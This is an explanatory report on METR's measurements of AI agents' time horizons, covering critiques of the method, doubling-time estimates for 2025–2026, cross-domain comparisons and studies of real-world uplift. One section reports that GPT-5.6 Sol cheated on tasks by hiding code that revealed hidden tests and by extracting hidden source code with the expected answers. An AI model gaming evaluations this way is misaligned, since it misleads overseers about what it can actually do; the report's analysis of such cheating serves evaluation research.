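Even random errors in the recorded task times tend to lengthen the best models' horizons, because many of the longest recorded times are overestimates. METR added artificial noise to the times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no random error. This lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly change.

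METR treats the human times as exact when it calculates confidence intervals for the horizons. Witkin objects that METR never calculated intervals for the times themselves, and he thinks those intervals would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in November 2026, the horizons' intervals became only 14% wider, since random errors on many tasks largely cancel out. Errors shared by all the timings don't cancel out, so if METR's contractors as a group were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of four hours could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours.

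The growth rate is more robust, because an error shared by every task doesn't change the slope of the trend line. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations.

Witkin replies that the errors vary with task length. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes seconds, but may finish a long one many times faster. The measured horizon doubled 10.2 times in six years, from about three seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors on METR's own code. If experts were that much faster on hour-long tasks and no faster on three-second ones, a rough calculation gives only six to eight doublings, one every 9 to 12 months instead of every 7.

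ErnestScribbler also suggests that stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. Horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. Timing errors are far too small to explain growth from seconds to hours, but the doubling time is less certain than the 10% figure suggests.

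### Tidy, isolated tasks

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledged. For example, none of them involve other agents, and few limit the agent's resources. Witkin thinks METR should have led with the results on the messier half of its tasks, where no model in the first study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

That low figure probably reflects the tasks' length as well as their messiness. On messier tasks under an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points, as they had on tidier ones. The best models must therefore have solved at least 40% of these shorter messy tasks, and the longer ones must have lowered the average.

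Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training, since about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR partly checked this by recalculating horizons without the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public along with their solutions. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all the drop came from removing a few RE-Bench research problems on which it had scored high. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. A few tasks can evidently change a leading model's horizon by hours even without contamination.

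A more basic objection is that a test made of automatically graded tasks probably overstates how well agents do other work, because developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can score. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, conceded this point. To avoid the problem entirely, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training, which he considers hard.

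METR's November 2026 suite includes more open-ended work. Models did worse than people at one task, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who had co-led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the change and was not surprised by such results. This part of the critique holds because the original time horizon describes tasks with a clear goal and a quick check. Applying it to other work requires separate evidence, such as company data on real tasks.

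### Fields other than software

METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, from science questions to self-driving, to find out whether the trend was specific to its own tasks. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, explains how it did so without rerunning any of the agents.

Public leaderboards often give only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both unknowns in the logistic curve, the horizon h and the slope β. METR therefore used the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.6, and searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks take people 5 minutes and the other half take 80 minutes, a curve with a 5-minute horizon predicts success on 50% of the short tasks and 8% of the long ones, which averages to 29%. A model that scores 29% overall is then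 assigned a horizon of 5 minutes.

The borrowed slope matters more when scores are very high or very low. In the same example, a score of 95% implies a horizon of 19 hours if β is 0.6, but less than 5 hours if it is really 1.2. METR could also estimate the slope where a benchmark reported separate results for easy and hard questions. When it tried the shortcut on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two.

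The human completion times were often rough too. Kwa timed himself on one set of math problems, and for another he estimated how long students should spend on each question of a three-hour exam.

| Field | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
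| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but time horizons and their growth rates differ widely between fields. Computer use was about two years behind software. The gap can be larger for physical tasks, and Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

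The time horizon method works poorly on video benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, mainly because a video's length has little to do with how hard the questions are. METR excluded benchmarks where the link between time and success was this weak. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, where o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs.

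In a reply to readers of Transformer, which had published his essay, Witkin objected that these benchmarks share the faults of METR's own. He said that annotators guessed many of the times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. He is right that these nine benchmarks are much weaker evidence than nine independent studies. They still make it unlikely that fast growth appears only because of the tasks METR chose, and the best score on OSWorld-Verified continued to rise rapidly, from 61% in September 2025 to 90% in August 2026.

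The larger gap is work that none of the benchmarks cover. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time is a poor predictor, a time horizon has little meaning, and a plain success rate is more informative.

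### Success only half the time

Many uses need an agent that succeeds far more often than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human time, and that one failure ruins the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

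S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting S to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the same agent would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time.

Ord compared the curve with METR's charts and found that it fitted roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter fewer. He asked for a proper statistical test. Hamilton (2026) ran one using the Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

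S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 60-minute horizon, using typical slopes for the last two.

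| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 19 min | 52 s | 25% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 min | 3 s | 35% | 9% |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 12 min | 18 s | 35% | 14% |

The logistic curve fits METR's data better than the half-life model, which overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, but the half-life model predicts 19. In Hamilton's analysis of 14 language models, the logistic fitted only slightly better than the Weibull overall, and each curve was the better fit for seven of the models. When METR compared several curves, a logistic with the same slope for every language model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

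At high success rates, the horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. The three 99% horizons in the table range from 3 to 52 seconds, and Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell such curves apart.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. METR's result seems the better guide because METR compared its curves with agents' actual success rates, which already reflect the unusually hard tasks.

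Hamilton took the falling failure rate as a sign that agents that survive the start of a task tend to finish it. Ord had mentioned a simpler explanation in a footnote to his first paper, which is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones, and a suite has equal numbers of both. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life fitted to the one-hour result would predict 20% for two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish between these explanations.

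Zhao also tested whether a long task is just a short one with more steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 steps. The same steps were harder in the longer chain, mostly because the model had to look up numbers in longer lists. This was not an agent task, but the result casts doubt on treating a two-day task as two one-day tasks in a row.

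Another criticism is that requiring a fixed success rate understates what models can do, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's contractors. On this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the contractors' success rates are a poor standard because the way METR paid them encouraged them to guess or give up early. The 50% horizon remains the most dependable of these measures for tracking progress, though it is a poor basis for deciding which tasks to give an agent.

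### Whether capability has a unit

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* interprets the logistic curve without a failure rate, by comparing tasks to opponents in chess. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives each player's chance of winning. If a task's rating is the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and an agent's rating is the logarithm of its horizon, the difference gives the agent's chance of success. If the agent's rating then rises steadily, its horizon grows exponentially.

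In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Lewis argued that the question of whether progress is steady or exponential has no answer. Measuring how fast something grows requires a scale on which each step means the same amount, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. Tests of ability don't provide such a scale. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

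Lewis shows that the same METR results can look like either steady or accelerating progress. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a success rate about six percentage points higher on METR's suite, so success rates plotted over time rise in roughly straight lines, while horizons curve upward. He makes a similar criticism of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and rises almost in a straight line. The spacing of its scores depends on the formula Epoch AI chose to convert test results into capability.

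The exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how long people take on harder tasks more than how fast AI is improving. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He says he would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer vastly faster, but few people would call the student thousands of times better at math.

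Treating time horizons as amounts of capability also leads to odd results. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to human time, because hours are real units. A two-hour task takes twice as much labor as a one-hour task, whatever capability is. So the claim that agents can now do tasks twice as long as they could seven months ago is meaningful without a theory of intelligence. Kwa defends the horizon in these terms, as the amount of continuous human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Forecasts of when agents will complete month-long tasks don't require a unit of capability either, but they depend on the past pattern continuing, and a pattern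 that looks natural on one axis can look strange on another.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can require a larger or smaller advance in an AI's ability, depending on where it starts. METR assumed a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. On their curve, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the jumps between early models on METR's chart were therefore smaller advances than they look.

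A task's length also depends on who does it, as the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers showed. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, the limit of the tasks they studied. Exponential growth fairly describes how the length of tasks agents could complete rose from seconds to hours, but it doesn't establish that capability grew exponentially, or that the step from a day's work to a month's will be as easy for an agent as the earlier ones.

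## How estimates of the doubling time changed, 2025–2026

METR's first study found that time horizons doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. Later estimates range from about three to seven months, depending on which tasks METR used and the year the trend line starts. During 2026 the best agents began to finish most of METR's tasks, which made the horizons of individual models much harder to estimate precisely.

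### A larger suite and a shorter doubling time

In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite, TH1, with TH1.1. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228 as METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. METR also revised 53 tasks. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of these long tasks in TH1 but only five in TH1.1, so it estimated the length of most of them.

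METR then recalculated the doubling time for three starting years. A doubling time of D days means horizons grow by a factor of 2^(365/D) per year. The last column applies that growth to 5.3 hours, the horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite.

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth, TH1.1 | 5.3 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
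| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The two suites agree in the first row partly because they share data. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons.

The starting year makes the larger difference. A line that starts in 2019 averages the slow growth of the early years with the faster growth since. A line that starts in 2024 shows only the recent pace, but it covers less than two years and few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Estimates can differ even for a single year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, whereas METR's first study had found 104 days for the models of 2024.

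The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between these two models alone, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one, which shortens the doubling time from about 170 days to about 150. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

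For models released since 2023, the new estimate of the doubling time is 131 days (95% interval: 107–161), and the old one is 165 days (129–211). The intervals overlap, but this is limited evidence that the estimate is stable, because 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1. The intervals show how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and such a set could have changed it more than TH1.1 did.

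METR also switched to different software for running the agents, and tested five models on the old tasks with both programs. With the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently, and both did better with the old software. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

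Some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from the time-horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. The best models had horizons in that range in 2023 and for most of 2024, so a modest improvement could double their horizons more than once. But growth stayed fast after their horizons passed 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days.

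### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reach the edge of the suite

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. The corrected horizons are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, an increase of 1.3 doublings, or about one every two months.

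A comparison over such a short period is weak evidence about the pace of progress. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so if Opus 4.5's figure was right, the true gain could have been anywhere from a tenth of a doubling to almost four doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally either. The overall trend hardly changed. Metavert later listed METR's doubling time as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158.

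In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a notice that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because METR often has to restart runs or repair tasks, and people check suspicious runs.

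### Why the intervals widen

To estimate where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and its estimated position depends on a handful of failures.

Suppose that a suite has 31 long tasks, that each takes a person 16 hours, and that the slope β of the curve is 0.6, as in METR's first study. The number of tasks a model solves then implies a horizon, with a rough 95% range from chance alone:

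| Long tasks solved | Implied horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 31 | 8 hours | 3 to 18 hours |
| 20 of 31 | 32 hours | 14 to 88 hours |
| 27 of 31 | 145 hours | 58 to 2,900 hours |
| 31 of 31 | no estimate possible | no upper limit |

The curve is so flat near the top that a small difference in the success rate corresponds to a large difference in the horizon. If the model in the third row had solved one more task, its implied horizon would have been more than 200 hours instead of 145. One broken task, or one wrong estimate of how long a task takes, can move the result by days of human work. METR's real intervals also allow for uncertainty in the slope, which this example leaves out.

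Adding long tasks to the test suite reduces the uncertainty in horizon estimates. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on the newer suite, TH1.1. However, three months after METR introduced TH1.1, Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the suite could measure.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate came to depend on how cheating was scored. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same type of scaffold, but did not publish the rate. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that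 gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

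The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, probably gives too low a figure, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

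METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't also be used as evidence for the trend.

### Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

For Anthropic's next models, METR relied on much smaller sets of tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to what the model could do, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend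 and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks.

For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from the developer, Anthropic: its scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

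METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check quickly. It based this judgment mainly on the restricted speedrun results and Anthropic's own information. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

These assessments are useful for decisions about a particular model, but "roughly on trend" and "a substantial step" can't be plotted alongside the 2025 horizons. The assessments also depend more on the company that made the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of 5.1 and 5.2 before METR approved the final text.

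### The November 2026 suite

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues presented results from TH2, the successor to TH1.1. It includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer, and more open-ended tasks. On verifiable tasks, capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. The summary gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, which matches the TH1.1 estimates for models since 2023.

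Most of TH2's human times are estimates. An error that affects only the long tasks would distort the trend as well as individual horizons, because only recent models can do those tasks. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were twice as long as they should be, the newest horizons would include one doubling that never happened. A doubling time measured as 131 days over three years would then really be about 149 days. Measured over a single year, it would really be about 200 days, so this error would most affect claims about a very recent acceleration.

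TH2 came with judgment tasks, whose results only an expert can assess. In one, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and in another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

There was still progress. METR rated the evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design could be above the bar without being useful if the bar is for competent work and METR would only use something better. The ratings are too coarse to yield a growth rate. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's coauthors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

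The fast doubling times of 2026 therefore describe verifiable tasks. Nobody has a comparable figure for judgment tasks, and it could be much longer.

### Evidence from other measures

If horizons grew faster only because METR changed its tasks, other measures should show no acceleration. Epoch AI checked several and found an acceleration in three, all based mainly on programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change there.

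The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post written after TH1.1 came out, the index began to rise faster in early 2024, around when time horizons did. The post estimates that horizons grow about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024. This is well below the 17-fold yearly growth implied by METR's 89-day doubling time, but both estimates show that growth sped up.

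METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on staff interviews and internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models. Its central estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress in that earlier period was already faster than in the years before 2024, so this is a second acceleration.

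The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which adds many of the company's internal benchmarks. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). As Lewis pointed out about the original index, the spacing of scores depends on the formula, so another reasonable formula might give a somewhat different ratio. The internal benchmarks also make the ratio hard for outsiders to check.

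Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding the newest of them raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9.

LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways to see how much the trend lines shaped the impression it gives. dprkay found that the points fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, the pace did increase, but part of the apparent acceleration was a single jump. The graph has too few points to show which description is better.

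### What could explain the acceleration

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the speed-up. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times changes doubling times by less than 10%, while METR's estimates for the trends starting in 2019 and in 2024 differ by more than 50%. A chance run of good models could still exaggerate the change in time horizons. Chance is less likely to explain why growth in the ECI also sped up at around the same time, although the two measures aren't independent, since they cover many of the same models and similar skills.

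Reinforcement learning is a second possible explanation. It works best where a program can check the result, so it should speed up progress in programming and mathematics more than in other work. Epoch AI's results fit this, including the lack of a clear change on WeirdML V2, a setup that recent training has not focused on. The weak results on METR's judgment tasks also fit, although those tasks may be harder.

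This explanation also implies that growth should eventually slow. A developer that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without a much bigger budget, but one that already devotes half can at most double it before the amount can only grow as fast as the budget. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's assessment instead found that growth accelerated at Anthropic up to October 2026. Reinforcement learning remains a good explanation for the change of pace in 2024, but it doesn't easily account for a further acceleration two years later.

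Greater spending on individual models could also produce a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the unusually large rise in ECI score from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Leaked information described Mythos as part of a new class of models larger than Opus, so the post suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than the trend would predict. If so, progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. The post also considers whether Anthropic had tuned the model to its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

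A single jump in model size should produce a one-time increase in scores, followed by improvement at the old rate. The scores of the later internal models don't fit that pattern, even in dprkay's version, where the rate stays higher after the one-time increase. Spending may well explain the increase, but something else has to explain the higher rate, unless spending also kept growing faster than before.

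The remaining explanation is that AI now does part of the research. This can hardly have caused the change in 2024, when the best agents had horizons of less than half an hour for most of the year, but it was much more plausible by 2026. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, argues from this and standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone make individual researchers there more than twice as productive, which is still far less than eightfold. The company's overall progress may rise less than its researchers' productivity, since experiments also take computing power and time.

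METR thinks AI help probably accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and more than half of the increase comes from AI, then without AI the pace would still have risen, but to less than about 1.45 times. EconoTimes notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can see that the scores rose faster but can't check how much of that was due to AI.

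## Test scores compared with real work, 2025–2026

Several groups have checked agents' scores on automatically graded tasks against real work. They timed people working with and without AI, asked software maintainers whether they would accept an agent's code, had professionals judge finished work, and counted how often researchers at an AI company got what they asked an agent for. Agents mostly did much worse by these standards than on test suites, but later results were better where the measurements were repeated.

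### How much faster people work with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

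In the same period, METR measured a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's Joel Becker compared the two results in a talk summarized by AI Engineer. The time horizon measures what an agent finishes alone, while the trial measured what happens when people add AI to their existing work. The people in the trial knew their projects well, so explaining a job to an agent and checking the result could easily take them longer than doing it themselves.

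The trial was also small. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzed it, assuming that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find that AI did anything from cutting the time taken by 55% to increasing it by 193%, even if AI did not improve. The reanalysis estimated a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed such developers down on average.

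METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

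METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

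METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that newer models "cause material acceleration". Both new intervals include zero, so this conclusion depends on METR's interviews and its reasoning about the missing tasks as well as the measured times. The conclusion is probably right, but the size of the speedup is unknown.

Asking workers how much AI helps them does not give a conclusive answer. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of this figure, and the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

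The size of the speedup also depends on which tasks one counts, a problem METR calls task substitution. Suppose a developer spends 38 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up and two hours on charts, which AI makes ten times faster. Her old week's work now takes 38.2 hours, a speedup of 5%. But she may start spending half of her 40-hour week on charts. That week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI, a speedup of 5.5 times. The value of her work has probably risen by an amount between these two figures, because she never thought the extra charts were worth making by hand.

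METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. All participants used AI to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

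Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so people had less reason to decline to take part, but the pilot also can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Running time is easy to measure, which makes this the kind of task where agents do best. The result is good evidence that model progress from February to June 2026 made a practical difference on one well-defined research task.

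### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge

Automatic tests check whether code works, but maintainers also have to look after it once it is merged. METR first measured the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge in August 2025, in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first productivity trial. It passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers found none of its code ready to merge. The code often lacked tests or documentation, or was poorly written. Bringing a passing solution up to standard would have taken a person 26 minutes on average. The whole task had taken people about 1.3 hours, so even these solutions could have saved time.

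A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected the original human fixes, which they reviewed without knowing their origin.

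The agents had only one attempt at each patch, whereas a human contributor would get feedback and revise, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Still, an agent that scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified would have scored closer to 40% if maintainers had judged each patch after a single reading. The share of patches that maintainers would accept also seemed to grow more slowly than the share that passed the benchmark's tests, but the evidence for this was weaker. No comparable study covers the agents of late 2026.

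### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 extended the comparison to other occupations, with very different results. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at GDPval's launch, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

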